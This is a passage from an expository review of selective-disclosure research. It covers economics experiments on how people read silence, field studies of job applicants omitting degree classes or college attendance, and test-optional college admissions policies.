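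Candidates can also have evidence about different qualities. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019), a sender has two attributes and can show only one. Suppose a candidate's value is the sum of two independent scores, each evenly spread from 0 to 100. If Anna shows an 80 that she picked at random, the selector expects 50 for the other score and 130 in total. If she picked the better of the two, the other is below 80, so the selector should expect 40 for it and 120 in total. The better score is more informative here, accounting for 75% of the variation in candidates' totals, compared with 50% for a random score.

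Candidates may still wish they could commit to showing one of their two scores at random. Suppose the selector accepts anyone with an expected total of at least 60. Then 90% get in if candidates show a random score, compared with 84% if they show the better one and the selector allows for it. But a candidate who can see both scores will always prefer to show the better one. If the selector doesn't realise this, 99% get in.

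Competition protects such a naive selector. If all candidates show the better of two scores, they all look too good, but the one with the highest displayed score is still the best choice. Hoffmann and colleagues find more generally that a selector's naivety doesn't affect its choice if the candidates are alike. The protection disappears if one candidate picks from two scores and another from ten.

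The candidates in these examples only want to persuade. In *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), the sender also wants the receiver to be well informed, but even a small wish to persuade can make communication much less accurate if nobody can commit. Experiments, such as the one Farina and colleagues ran in 2026, can test how well people discount selected evidence.

The obvious fix is to let candidates show all their evidence. Di Tillio and colleagues find that if senders can show all the data they have collected, and cannot commit to withholding any, they end up disclosing all of it. The selector could also choose which referees to call, so that it hears from a random three of ten instead of the best three. But reading takes time, and if luck is normally distributed, the best few results from a large pool can be very informative. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if each item takes effort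 to read, the selector may then prefer to keep the limit.

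## Do people in experiments draw the worst conclusion from silence?

In experiments, most people treat silence as bad news but underestimate how bad it is. These results only partly support Grossman's claim that buyers need no experience to draw the worst conclusion from silence.

### A game with five numbers

Jin and colleagues tested unraveling with their five-number game, in which nobody with more than a 1 should stay silent. They recruited 212 students at New York University, who each played 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and made one the candidate and the other the selector. The candidate saw a number and could show it or send a blank. The selector then guessed the number to the nearest half.

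A selector earned 110 points for a correct guess, 90 for missing by one and 57 for missing by two. The candidate's points depended only on the guess, rising from −29 for a guess of 1 to 17 for a 2, 57 for a 3 and 110 for a 5. Everybody knew the payoffs, candidates couldn't lie, and showing the number was free.

In the first version of the experiment, players did not learn the hidden numbers after each round, because shoppers seldom learn what sellers withhold. Jin and colleagues ran a second version in which 34 students learned the number, the guess and the payoffs after every round.

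| Number | Shown, no feedback | Shown, with feedback (last ten rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 28% |
| 2 | 41% | 85% |
| 3 | 89% | 100% |
| 4 or 5 | 98% | 100% |

Without feedback, unraveling stopped at the 2s. Hidden numbers averaged 1.58, and selectors guessed 2.02 on average. Two thirds of the guesses were 2 or lower, and selectors lost less than 3 points by making them instead of the best guess, 1.5. But 18% of guesses were 3, the average of all five numbers, as if the blank contained no information. Selectors lost about 26 points by guessing 3. Guesses varied mostly between people and very little from round to round, so the same selectors kept making the same mistake.

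People who guessed too high after a blank seem to have known roughly how candidates behaved but failed to think through what a blank implied. Jin and colleagues repeated the game with 120 people at Harvard and then asked them how often candidates had shown each number. Their answers were roughly right, but their guesses after a blank were 0.35 higher than those answers implied. In another test, 38 of the New York students had to guess numbers that they themselves had hidden in earlier rounds. They guessed too high by 0.34 on average, although they presumably knew their own habits.

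Kindness doesn't explain the high guesses. When 26 students guessed again in a version where the guess no longer affected the candidate, their guesses rose by 0.27, which suggests that some had been punishing silence. Risk aversion had no detectable effect. Selectors still guessed too high when the scale had ten numbers instead of five. They guessed 3.2, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.5.

Feedback did help. By the last ten rounds, 82% of guesses after a blank were 1, as the theory predicts. In older auction experiments, buyers also learned to assume the worst over several rounds. Jin and colleagues doubt that such feedback is practical, because nobody tells diners a restaurant's hygiene grade after the meal. They therefore tried giving players a summary of the first 45 rounds. A list of how often candidates had shown and hidden each number raised disclosure of 2s from 46% to 74% in the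 next five rounds. Telling players only the average of the numbers shown did not help, and their guesses moved slightly further from the best one.

### A rival candidate

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, kept the same numbers and payoffs but had two candidates compete. The 173 participants in Nottingham played 30 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. In the competitive version, the selector saw both candidates' messages, guessed both numbers and named a preferred candidate. The computer then paid only one candidate, with a 75% chance of choosing the preferred one.

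| Number | Shown, one candidate | Shown, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition led candidates to reveal more, and selectors earned more as a result. But selectors' guesses about hidden numbers hardly changed, from 2.29 with one candidate to 2.23 with two, a difference that could easily be chance. The true average of hidden numbers fell from 1.85 to 1.62, so the error grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Selectors guessed about the same whether or not the other candidate had shown a number, although Sheth had expected a blank to look more suspicious beside a rival's number.

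Sheth also asked selectors how often they thought candidates showed each number. With one candidate, these beliefs implied a guess of 1.99, so most of the error again came from selectors not guessing in line with their beliefs. With two candidates, the beliefs implied a guess of 2.09, and most of the error came from the beliefs themselves, because selectors had not noticed how open the candidates had become.

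Competition worked here because selectors preferred candidates who showed something. When one candidate showed a 2 and the other sent a blank, selectors preferred the 2 in 74 of 78 cases. They even preferred a proven 1 to a blank in six of seven cases. But Sheth paid selectors for guessing accurately, which is easy when the number is visible. An employer wants the better candidate, and an employer who guesses that a blank hides a 2.2 would choose it over a proven 2. The gain from competition may therefore not carry over to hiring.

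Sheth compares these results with an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2017), in which sellers held several pieces of evidence and buyers bid for the product. Two competing sellers also revealed more than a single seller did in that experiment. But the buyers' bids did not account for sellers choosing which evidence to show, and competition did not make the buyers better off. Sheth attributes this to the buyers' harder task. They had to work out how much to discount evidence that a seller had picked, whereas Sheth's selectors could copy a displayed number.

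### A second number to hide

Real candidates have more than one quality, and an application that proves one but omits another should make the omission easy to notice. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the one-number game for 50 rounds in fixed roles, without feedback and with whole-number guesses. In the other half, each candidate drew two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could show both, one or neither. The selector guessed each number, and one of the two, chosen at random, determined the payoffs.

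Candidates disclosed low numbers more often when they had two numbers. Disclosure of 2s rose from 29% to 51%, and of 1s from 6% to 16%, while disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. In 37% of rounds, the candidate showed exactly one number, usually the higher one.

Selectors became less suspicious, if anything. Their average guess for a hidden number rose from 2.25 to 2.58, while the true average stayed below 2. Someone who sees a 2 beside a blank should suspect that the blank is a 1. Selectors often guessed that the hidden number was higher than the one shown, and treated the decisions to show one number and hide the other as if different people had made them.

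Farina and Leccese also paid participants to state their beliefs, which explain why candidates revealed their numbers. Candidates expected selectors to guess about 1.97 if they hid both numbers and 1.75 if they hid only one. They assumed selectors would reason about hidden numbers in a way that selectors did not, and this mistake cost them money. By a rough calculation from the guesses, a hidden number in the two-number game earned its owner about 36 points on average, while a revealed 2 earned 17.

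### Picking the best from a larger pool

In the games described so far, candidates can only conceal information. Farina and colleagues compared this with selection, where candidates choose which of many items to show. They ran six versions with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Players kept the same roles for 30 rounds, this time with full feedback.

The candidate sees whether an urn is red or yellow, with each color equally likely, and draws balls from it. Each ball carries a letter. In the red urn 45% of balls are As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and in the yellow urn the shares are reversed. The candidate may show one ball out of 1, 10 or 50 drawn, or three balls out of 3, 10 or 50. The selector then states the percentage chance that the urn is red, and the candidate earns one point for each percentage point stated. The more accurate the selector's estimate, the higher the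 selector's chance of a prize.

When a candidate draws only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82%, and selectors' average estimate was also 82%. With 50 balls to choose from, a candidate with a yellow urn can find an A more than 99% of the time. If every candidate showed the best ball, an A would be almost no evidence of a red urn, and the right answer would be 50%. Selectors said 64%, so they discounted the evidence, but not enough.

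Farina and colleagues compared each answer with the best one, given how candidates actually behaved. In the two versions without a choice of balls, selectors were too optimistic about blanks by 10 and 15 points. In the versions with a choice, they were too optimistic about the balls they saw by 5 to 12 points. The two mistakes are similar in size, but picked balls were far more common than blanks. When candidates could show their only ball, a third of messages were blank, and the mistakes about blanks added 3.4 points to the average error. When candidates could pick one ball from ten, they had little reason to stay silent, so nearly every message contained a picked ball, and the average error was 11.7 points.

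The next table shows how much selectors learned, measured by the correlation between the urn's colour and an answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the selector always knew the colour. The middle column shows what a perfect reasoner would have learned from the messages candidates actually sent.

| Balls shown, of balls drawn | Theory | Available from candidates' messages | Learned by selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
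| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Candidates with 50 balls to choose from revealed far more to selectors than the theory predicts. Most showed their best balls, but a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did so only when the urn was red. When the urn was yellow, they held back As that would have misled the selector and often showed Ds. When candidates could show three of 50 balls, this minority made up 17% of candidates and earned 51 points a round, against 65 for those who always showed their best. When candidates could show three of ten, the gap was wider, at 32 points against 60.

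These candidates sometimes convey accurate information by withholding a good ball, so requiring everyone to show a ball would help selectors less than one might expect. In a simulation of the one-ball game, Farina and colleagues found that compulsory disclosure left the correlation at 0.32, or raised it to 0.34 if selectors also interpreted the balls better.

### Doctors with a missing rating

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells readers that they are in a game, and they may not notice that information is missing. *Mind The (Information) Gap*, by Sah and Read, reports six experiments about choosing a doctor online, four on patients and two on the people who decide what to disclose. The patients were role-playing and, unlike the selectors above, had no payoff table.

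In the first experiment, 493 people saw four of a doctor's five ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated the fifth. Sah and Read told one group that they had removed the rating at random, and the average estimate was 77. It was 76 in the group told that the doctor "did not provide" the rating, and fell to 70 only when they used the word "refused".

In the second experiment, Sah and Read asked 1,104 people how likely they were to choose a Dr Green. Some saw a trustworthiness rating from 51 to 99, and others saw one of four kinds of gap in its place. Sah and Read compared the answers to calculate the rating at which a doctor would do equally well by showing or hiding it.

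| What the profile shows | Doctor does better to hide a rating below |
|---|---|
| No mention of trustworthiness | 87 |
| The heading, with an empty box | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

A doctor rated 52, almost the lowest possible rating, would do better to openly refuse to publish the rating than to publish it. Patients put their chance of choosing such a doctor at 35 out of 100 if they saw the rating and 49 if they saw that the doctor had refused to publish it.

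Prompting people to explain a missing rating rarely led them to assume the worst. In the third experiment, with 709 people, the missing item was a doctor's rating of one to five stars. Sah and Read asked half of the participants to explain why it was missing before judging the doctor. This made them less likely to choose a doctor who "did not provide" the rating, but had no reliable effect if the doctor had "declined" to provide it. Most people suspected that the rating was poor, but they thought a doctor would publish any rating of about three stars or higher, and only one participant inferred a rating of one star.

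In the fourth experiment, 117 students compared four doctors. One, Dr X, had a strong conflict of interest and a trustworthiness of 50. Students rated their likelihood of choosing Dr X at 48 when the profile said that Dr X "declined to disclose" these facts and at 45 when they saw the facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sah and Read conclude that people assumed the worst only in this experiment, where the silence was obvious and they could compare several profiles.

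This result is weak support for that conclusion. An experiment with four groups of about 29 students could easily miss a moderate difference, and Dr X's rating of 50 was above the worst possible rating of 30. A comparison alone clearly isn't enough, since it didn't change the guesses of Sheth's selectors. Much of the effect may have come from the explicit word "declined".

### Selectors' inferences and candidates' choices

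The games with five numbers make it possible to divide the blame. In theory, hidden numbers average 1 and selectors guess 1. The gap between 1 and the true average comes from candidates who hide better numbers, and the gap between the true average and the guess comes from selectors. (The average for the feedback game follows from its disclosure rates, if all numbers came up equally often.)

| Game | True average of hidden numbers | Selectors' guess |
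|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 1 |
| Jin and colleagues, no feedback | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| Sheth, one candidate | 1.85 | 2.29 |
| Sheth, two candidates | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Farina and Leccese, one number | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | 1.87 | 2.58 |
| Jin and colleagues, with feedback | 1.17 | 1.23 |

Much of candidates' hiding is a sensible reply to selectors' mistakes, so candidates deserve less of the blame than the table suggests, though they seem to contribute more than selectors in most rows. In the first game of Jin and colleagues, a blank earned the candidate about 15 points, judging by the spread of guesses. Showing a 1 earned −29, a 2 earned 17, and a 3 earned 57. So candidates should have hidden a 1, shown a 3 or more, and not minded much about a 2, which is very nearly what they did. Excluding the 2s, only about 5% of the average candidate's choices went against their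 own interest. In their 2021 published version, Jin and colleagues add that candidates' beliefs about selectors were accurate on average, and that many selectors were not skeptical enough.

Candidates also made some mistakes. In the one-candidate games of Sheth and of Farina and Leccese, more than a quarter of the 3s stayed hidden, which can't have helped the candidates who held them. Farina and Leccese also point to an earlier experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, in which workers revealed too little even though the employer was played by a computer, which cannot be naive. Other candidates were too open, like those who showed 2s because they overrated selectors, or who left the As in the urn. Even so, the selector's inference looks like the main cause in these games.

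A candidate's best choice therefore depends less on the theory than on how the particular selector reads a blank. Crudely converted from a 1-to-5 scale to Clara's 0-to-100 scale, the guesses of inexperienced selectors in the one-candidate games put a blank at 26 to 32. Anna and Boris should show their certificates, and for Clara, with her 30, it is a close call. On the same conversion, Sah and Read's doctors should hide any rating below about 28 if the profile is marked "refused", but any rating below about 74 if the profile doesn't mention ratings at all. In the second case, Boris would do better to leave out his 55. Selectors who have had feedback read a blank as only about 6, so Clara should send them her certificate.

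## Do applicants to jobs and colleges disclose everything?

Employers and admissions officers read far more applications than selectors in laboratory games do, so they have had more chance to learn what a missing result means. Yet many applicants leave out results they could show, and in the largest field experiment employers treated a missing result as an average one.

### Graduates who leave out their degree class

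British universities award nearly all their degrees in four classes: first, upper second (2:1), lower second (2:2) and third. Every graduate has a class, stating it on a CV takes no effort, and employers can ask to see proof before the job starts. If unraveling were complete, only graduates with thirds would leave the class out, and employers would read a blank as a third.

Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, tested how employers respond to disclosure. They invented 22 recent graduates and wrote five versions of each graduate's CV, identical except for the degree class. Between May 2019 and September 2021 they sent 12,301 applications for graduate jobs advertised on Monster.co.uk, choosing the version at random and avoiding adverts that demanded a minimum class. They counted a reply as positive if the employer offered an interview or wanted to talk further.

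| Degree class on the CV | Positive replies |
|---|---|
| First | 15.0% |
| 2:1 | 13.1% |
| Left out | 12.6% |
| 2:2 | 11.3% |
| Third | 10.3% |

A graduate with a third would get about a fifth more positive replies by leaving out their degree class, a statistically significant difference. The differences between leaving it out and listing a 2:1 or a 2:2 could easily be due to chance, so an omitted class falls somewhere in the middle of the scale, but this experiment isn't precise enough to show exactly where.

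Employers replied more often with each step up in degree class, so they preferred better degrees, as the fourth assumption of the unraveling argument requires. The first two assumptions also held, because every applicant had evidence of their class and could show it for free. The assumption most likely to have failed is the sixth, that the selector infers a weak result when a candidate leaves it out.

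The mistake might have come from software rather than people. If some employers automatically discarded CVs that mentioned a third, blanks would get through more often than thirds before anyone read them. Lane and Zhou wrote to employers who had replied positively and got 31 usable answers. None described a filter that would remove a third and keep a blank. One recruiter searched for CVs that mentioned a first when the job required it, but that search would also remove blanks. Filters could explain the whole gap only if about 18% of employers used them, in which case a survey of 31 would almost certainly have found one. Lane and Zhou also ran pairs of CVs through nine online rating tools, and every tool gave the blank and the third the same score.

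Some employers may not have noticed that the class was missing. Of the 2,421 applications that left it out, only one got a first reply asking for it, although employers often asked about other things, such as where the applicant lived.

Employers may be right not to assume that a graduate who omits their degree class got a third-class degree. About a third of recent graduates on Monster.co.uk leave out their class, according to *Voluntary quality disclosure in the Labour market* (Lane and Zhou, 2025). Nationally, only 24% of graduates in 2018–19 finished below a 2:1. If the site's users resemble graduates in general, then even if everyone below a 2:1 left out their class, more than a quarter of those who did so would have a 2:1 or a first.

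Employers who inferred nothing from a blank would treat the applicant as an average graduate. Given the reply rates above, they would reply positively about 12.4% to 14.1% of the time, depending on how many graduates have firsts. The observed rate of 12.6% is near the bottom of that range, so employers may have been slightly suspicious of blanks or not suspicious at all.

Lane and Zhou conclude that unraveling theory neither predicts what people do nor gives applicants useful advice. They seem right about the advice for graduates with third-class degrees, at least up to the interview. The experiment stopped there, and an employer who later asks for the certificate may lose interest in the applicant.

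### Dropouts who leave out college

An employer can tell when a graduate has left a degree class off a CV, but cannot tell whether an applicant who lists no college ever went to one.

Kreisman, Smith and Arifin (2021), in *Labor Market Signaling and the Value of College*, matched resumes from a large American jobs board to enrollment records. They kept only men, because women more often change their surnames, which makes matching harder. About a third of the men who had attended exactly one college and left without a degree did not mention the college (33% in a sample matched by name and high school, and 32% in another matched by rare names). Among men who had earned a degree, only 4% to 7% left the college out.

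Men were about 17 percentage points less likely to omit their college enrollment for each additional year they had been enrolled. Men from colleges whose students had higher test scores also omitted it less often. A man's own test score made no difference once Kreisman and colleagues controlled for which college he attended and how long he was there.

An unfinished degree is both good and bad news about an applicant, because it shows that he got into college and that he left. If he expects employers to hold leaving against him, he can omit it and pass for someone who never enrolled. This violates the first assumption, that everyone has evidence and the selector knows it. The study covers only what applicants chose to list, so it does not show whether employers prefer a high-school graduate to a dropout.

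Resumes also violate the argument's assumption that whatever candidates disclose can be verified. Kreisman and colleagues found that more than 20% of the job-seekers they checked had lied about a degree or about attending college. Lies were most common about degrees in business, the humanities and general studies, and least common in fields such as health care and education, where employers can easily check a qualification. If employers suspect such lies, applicants gain less by listing a real degree.

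### Applicants who choose whether to send a test score

American colleges used to require most applicants to send a score from the SAT or the ACT. Under a *test-optional* policy, the applicant decides whether to send one, and under a *test-blind* policy, the college ignores scores. In 2019, about a third of the 900 or more colleges that took the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. Dessein and colleagues report that the share reached 95% in the 2021–22 season, after the pandemic closed many test centers.

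The share of students reporting an SAT score fell from 73% in 2019–20 to 40% a year later, according to Common Application figures cited in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025).

*Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on which applicants withhold information. It uses records from College Board and 50 fairly selective colleges for students applying to start in fall 2021, including SAT scores that the colleges could not see. In the main sample, 275,920 applicants who had taken the SAT sent 503,247 applications, and only 44% of those applications included the score.

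Applicants sent a college their scores less than half the time when the scores were very low by its standards, and about 90% of the time when they were at or above the 80th percentile of its enrolled students. Nearly all applicants would have sent their scores if they had expected colleges to assume the worst about those who didn't. If applicants had not thought about the choice, their scores would not have affected whether they sent them.

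Applicants also considered the rest of their application. Among those with a score at the college's 25th percentile, applicants with grades around B sent it about 75% of the time, and those with grades of A or A+ only about 35%. A college that estimates a missing score from grades will assume a higher one for an A student, who therefore has more to lose by revealing a mediocre result. Applicants who disclosed to some colleges but not others tended to send their score to colleges where it compared well with current students' scores. McManus and colleagues found only modest differences by race and parents' education, so this understanding was not limited to teenagers from college-educated families.

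Most of these colleges had promised not to penalize a missing score, but their wording varied. At those that still stressed the value of tests, applicants with scores around the 10th percentile disclosed them half the time, and those above the 40th percentile did so more than 90% of the time. At colleges that played down tests, even applicants in the upper half disclosed only about 60% of the time. The rates differed partly because more selective colleges tended to stress tests.

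Sending a score cost almost nothing, because many colleges let applicants type it into the form and don't ask for the official report until after admitting them. But the first assumption failed that season, because many applicants had no score. McManus and colleagues found that in places where the pandemic had cut testing most, people with low scores were less likely to reveal them.

### Keeping a promise or failing to suspect

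At 56% of the colleges, among applicants in the bottom quarter by score, those who withheld their scores had an admission rate at least three percentage points higher than those who sent them. In the top quarter, those who sent their scores did better by the same margin at 58% of the colleges. McManus and colleagues conclude that colleges were generally able to keep their promise.

The comparison is rough because it does not hold grades constant. Among applicants with the same score, those who withheld it had better grades, so their grades may explain some of their advantage.

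Even if the whole advantage came from silence, it could have arisen in at least three ways:

- Admissions officers did not stop to think that a blank probably hid a low score, like many of the selectors in the laboratory.
- They realized it, but chose to honor the college's promise.
- They drew the correct inference, which was mild that year because many blanks came from people who had not been able to take a test.

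The first two explanations violate the sixth assumption, and the third violates the first assumption. Admission records cannot distinguish the three, since each predicts that low scorers gain by withholding their scores. A researcher could learn more by asking officers to guess the missing scores. Officers who guessed too high would be insufficiently suspicious, while officers who guessed correctly and admitted the applicants anyway would be keeping a promise. The British employers had made no promise, so a failure to notice or to suspect better explains their behavior.

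Whether a college is naive about blanks or understands what it is doing matters little to an applicant, who needs to know only how the college will treat a blank. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether the college's policy will last. Suspicion of blanks can grow with experience, as it did in the games with feedback, so a college that was naive in 2021 may stop being naive, while one that understands what it is doing can keep its policy for as long as it likes.

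### Why a college might prefer not to know

A college that requires scores can still admit a student with a low one, so it is odd that a college would choose to have less information. Dessein and colleagues suggest that the reason is social pressure from "society", their term for alumni, parents, newspapers, courts and other outsiders who object to some admission decisions. Society judges each decision on the information the college has, and does not blame the college for failing to collect more.

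Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and society wants the college to admit applicants who score above 40. The college suffers a penalty equal to the size of society's objection, so admitting someone who scored 10 brings a penalty of 30. If the college sees all the scores and admits everybody, its average penalty is 8. If it sees none, society knows only that the average applicant scores 50, which is above 40, so it doesn't object to admitting everyone and the penalty falls to 0. Hiding the scores also helps a college that wants to reject everybody, by reducing its average penalty from 18 to 10.

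A test-optional policy lets the college hide only some of the scores. Suppose it wants only students who score above 60. It can announce that it will treat a missing score as 60 and admit only applicants with higher scores. Applicants at 60 or below then don't submit their scores. Society correctly infers that these applicants average 30 and agrees that the college should reject them. The college gets exactly the students it wants without dispute, although society would have liked to admit those between 40 and 60.

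The best score to assign when an applicant leaves it blank depends on whether the college is more or less demanding than society for that kind of applicant. Dessein and colleagues use the examples of fencers, whom the college likes more than society does, and applicants from New Jersey, whom it likes less. The table uses their thresholds for New Jersey and invented ones for fencers. The college cares equally about its own wishes and society's objections, so when it must see every score, it sets its threshold halfway between the one it prefers and the one society prefers.

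| | Fencers | New Jersey applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Society wants those above | 40 | 25 |
| The college wants those above | 10 | 55 |
| Scores required: the college admits those above | 25 | 40 |
| Scores optional: a blank counts as | 100 | 50 |
| Scores optional: the college admits | everyone | those above 50 |

Since the college treats a fencer's missing score as a perfect one, no fencer has any reason to submit a score. Fencers average 50, which is high enough to satisfy society, so the college admits them all. It would rather reject those below 10, but it cares more about avoiding a dispute with society. For applicants from New Jersey, the college treats a missing score as 50, because those who don't submit scores then average 25, which is just low enough for society to accept their rejection.

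Fencers with scores below 25 gain from the optional policy, and New Jersey applicants with scores between 40 and 50 lose. In this model, any group gains if the college favors it more than society does and loses if the college favors it less. Compared with requiring scores, the optional policy never makes society better off. It never makes the college worse off, because the college could always treat missing scores as so low that everyone discloses.

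In this theory, the college understands what an applicant's silence means. It deliberately violates the sixth assumption by committing to a number for silent applicants that differs from their true average.

### When the college cannot choose the number

Many colleges promise not to penalize applicants who withhold a score, which limits how they can treat those applicants. Suppose a college must count every missing score as 50, the overall average. Applicants who scored below 50 then withhold their scores, and the college knows that they really average 25. Whether they get in depends on the rest of their application, because the college requires a lower score from people with better records.

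- With a strong record, the bar might be 20. The silent applicants average more than that, so the college admits them all, and those below 20 get in only because scores are optional.
- With a middling record, the bar might be 40. The silent applicants fall short on average and the college rejects them, including those between 40 and 50 whom it would have admitted if it had seen their scores.
- With a weak record, the bar might be 70. Nobody below 50 would have got in anyway, so the policy changes nothing.

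If a college promises not to penalize applicants who withhold a score, and counts a missing score as 50, it may reject an applicant with a middling record who withholds a 45. Sending the score would not help, because the college would break its promise if it admitted the applicant with a 45 but rejected the same record with no score. The promise can therefore harm the applicants it seems to protect.

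The college may also be worse off for making the promise. Dessein and colleagues prove that, under any fixed rule for treating missing scores that discards useful information, a college does better to require scores if social pressure is weak enough or its own preferences are close enough to society's. They use this result to interpret the decisions by Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins to require scores again. Both colleges said they had learned from their own data how useful scores were, which would have brought their view of tests closer to the public's.

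Admitting applicants who withhold their scores is less attractive to a college when its competitors require scores. Suppose a college admits such applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60, while an equally attractive rival requires scores and admits those above 40. Half of the applicants above 40 will go to the rival, but everyone below 40 will accept the first college's offer. The applicants it admits average 30, but those who enroll average only 26.

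Banning the use of race in admissions can push a college to ignore test scores. If the college favors a group with a lower average score and can no longer consider group membership directly, it will want to give scores less weight than society does. Going test-blind lets it do so with less conflict. In an example from Dessein and colleagues, society supports the ban but can end up worse off once the college stops looking at scores.

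All of this is theoretical, and the paper does not measure social pressure. Other explanations also fit the same policies. The paper's main support is opinion polling, such as a 2022 Pew survey in which 39% of Americans thought test scores should be a major factor in admissions, while only about a quarter thought race or family ties to the college should be a factor at all.

### Why requiring scores is usually at least as good

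Optional test scores are hard to justify without social pressure or something like it. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik prove in *The Test-Optional Puzzle* that, under the conditions set out below, a college can always do at least as well by requiring scores.

1. Take any test-optional policy, with its rules for people who send scores and people who do not.
2. Now require everyone to send a score, and add a question to the form: "Would you have sent this if it were optional?"
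3. Treat applicants who answer yes as the old policy treated people who sent their scores. Treat those who answer no as it treated blanks, ignoring the score.
4. Every applicant faces the same choices as before and gets the same result, so nobody has a reason to study, apply or answer differently.
5. The college is now exactly as well off as under the optional policy. Since it also has the missing scores, it can use them if that would improve its decisions.

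The result holds even if some students find it much harder than others to prepare for the test and the college cannot tell which ones. It therefore counters the common argument that scores are unfair to disadvantaged students. A college that knows a 1,300 means more from one school than from another can adjust for this, but only if it sees the score.

The proof assumes that the college can commit to any admission policy, that it cares only about the outcome and not about who can see the scores, that applicants behave as the theory predicts, and that everyone can take the test at no direct cost. Social pressure violates the second assumption, because a college under scrutiny benefits from not having scores that its critics could see.

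Other conditions can fail too. Some students may refuse to apply anywhere that requires a test, and admissions officers may give scores more weight than the college would like. A college might also want to advertise that it values things other than test scores. Dessein and colleagues consider the burden of taking the test small outside a pandemic, since the SAT takes about three hours and low-income students can have the $60 fee waived, but they accept that students may disagree.

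Without a commitment from colleges, an optional policy would be no better than a compulsory one, because it would unravel and produce the same result. Many applicants do withhold their scores, which suggests that they believe the colleges' promises.

### Sixteen ways of counting a blank

Chen and Jin studied disclosure in a laboratory game in which 285 students at the University of Maryland acted as applicants and a computer acted as the college. Each student played 50 rounds in groups of about 16. Players had a public number, standing for grades and other visible achievements, and a private number from 1 to 5, standing for a test score. The two were positively correlated. The computer always received the public number, but received the private one only if the player revealed it. It added the two numbers, using a guess for the private one if it was hidden, and admitted the half of the group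 with the highest totals.

When a player hid a score, the computer guessed it based partly on the player's public number. In the harsher of two versions, the guess averaged about 1.6 for players whose public number was 1 and about 3.6 for those whose public number was 5. In the more generous version, the averages were 2.9 and 4.9. Players did not know the formula, but they learned their own results and some statistics about who had been admitted.

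A player whose private number is 3 should therefore reveal it in both versions if their public number is the lowest, and hide it in both if their public number is the highest. Most players did so. In the later rounds, 90% of players with the lowest public number revealed the 3 in the harsher version and 82% in the generous one, compared with 21% and 12% of those with the highest. Chen and Jin call this effect "reverse unraveling", although no chain of withdrawals takes place. A strong record makes a blank worth more, much as it did for the applicants with A grades.

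Chen and Jin then estimated how players decide and simulated 16 other ways of counting an unreported test score, along with compulsory and test-blind admission. The most generous gave three quarters of the weight to the highest possible score, and the harshest gave three quarters to the lowest. They judged each policy by the average test score of those admitted and by how widely their public numbers varied, which they used as a measure of diversity.

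Requiring scores beat 11 of the 16 optional policies on both measures, and ignoring scores was worse than everything else on both. The other five optional policies produced a more varied group than requiring scores did, but with lower scores. The group was more varied because, under the harshest policies, some players with good public numbers hid mediocre scores without realizing how much this would hurt their chances, and lost places to players with poor public numbers and excellent scores. When the simulated applicants knew the formula, requiring scores did best on both measures.

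These rankings depend on the main simulation's assumption that everyone has a score. When Chen and Jin assumed instead that nobody with the lowest public number took the test, and only half of those with the middle number did, most optional policies produced a more varied group than requiring scores. When the gaps in access to the test were smaller, requiring scores still did better than ignoring them on both measures.

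### Who got in when scores became optional

Actual changes in admissions only partly matched the simulation. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) tracks applications and enrollment from 2018 to 2021 using data from the largest American application platform. Once scores became optional, students from underrepresented groups did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates, and those colleges still received plenty of applications from high scorers. But elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores.

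According to Dessein and colleagues, students with strong records but weak test scores should gain when a college promises not to penalize silence. In the simulation these students are privileged, but the students Avery and colleagues describe were more often from low-income families or the first in their family to go to college. High grades were evidently a poor sign of privilege among them, which weakens Chen and Jin's claim that optional scores reduce diversity. Less selective colleges also enrolled more high scorers, so some strong students may have ended up at colleges below their level.

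The pandemic changed many other things in those years, so it is hard to say how much of this the policy caused. *Exploring Test-Optional Admissions Policies* (2025) describes the wider research on diversity and enrollment as mixed.

A few prominent colleges have since gone back to requiring test scores. Chen and Jin list MIT, Dartmouth, Yale, Brown and the University of Texas at Austin among them as of April 2025. The great majority of colleges were still test-optional then, and the University of California did not accept scores at all.

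### What schools reveal about themselves

Schools also compete for applicants, and they are no more open than the students. Luca and Smith studied business schools that don't mention their rankings, and Lane and Zhou's survey of earlier research includes a similar result for British universities. Rankings are public, so a school that omits its own hides it only from readers who don't look it up.

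Optional scores give colleges a subtler way to look better, because rankings use students' test scores and a test-optional college can report the average of only those who chose to send one. At the University of Texas at Austin, 42% of applicants for fall 2024 sent scores, according to figures that Chen and Jin quote. The median SAT score was 1,420 among those who sent scores and 1,160 among those who did not. If the medians equal the averages, the average for all applicants would be about 1,270, and counting only the scores sent would raise it by about 150 points.

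This breaks the third assumption, because readers see only selected evidence. They could correct for this if they knew what share of students had sent scores, just as a selector who knows how many referees a candidate had can discount three references. Conlin, Dickert-Conlin and Chapman found signs that test-optional colleges consider the effect on their rankings when they decide whom to admit.
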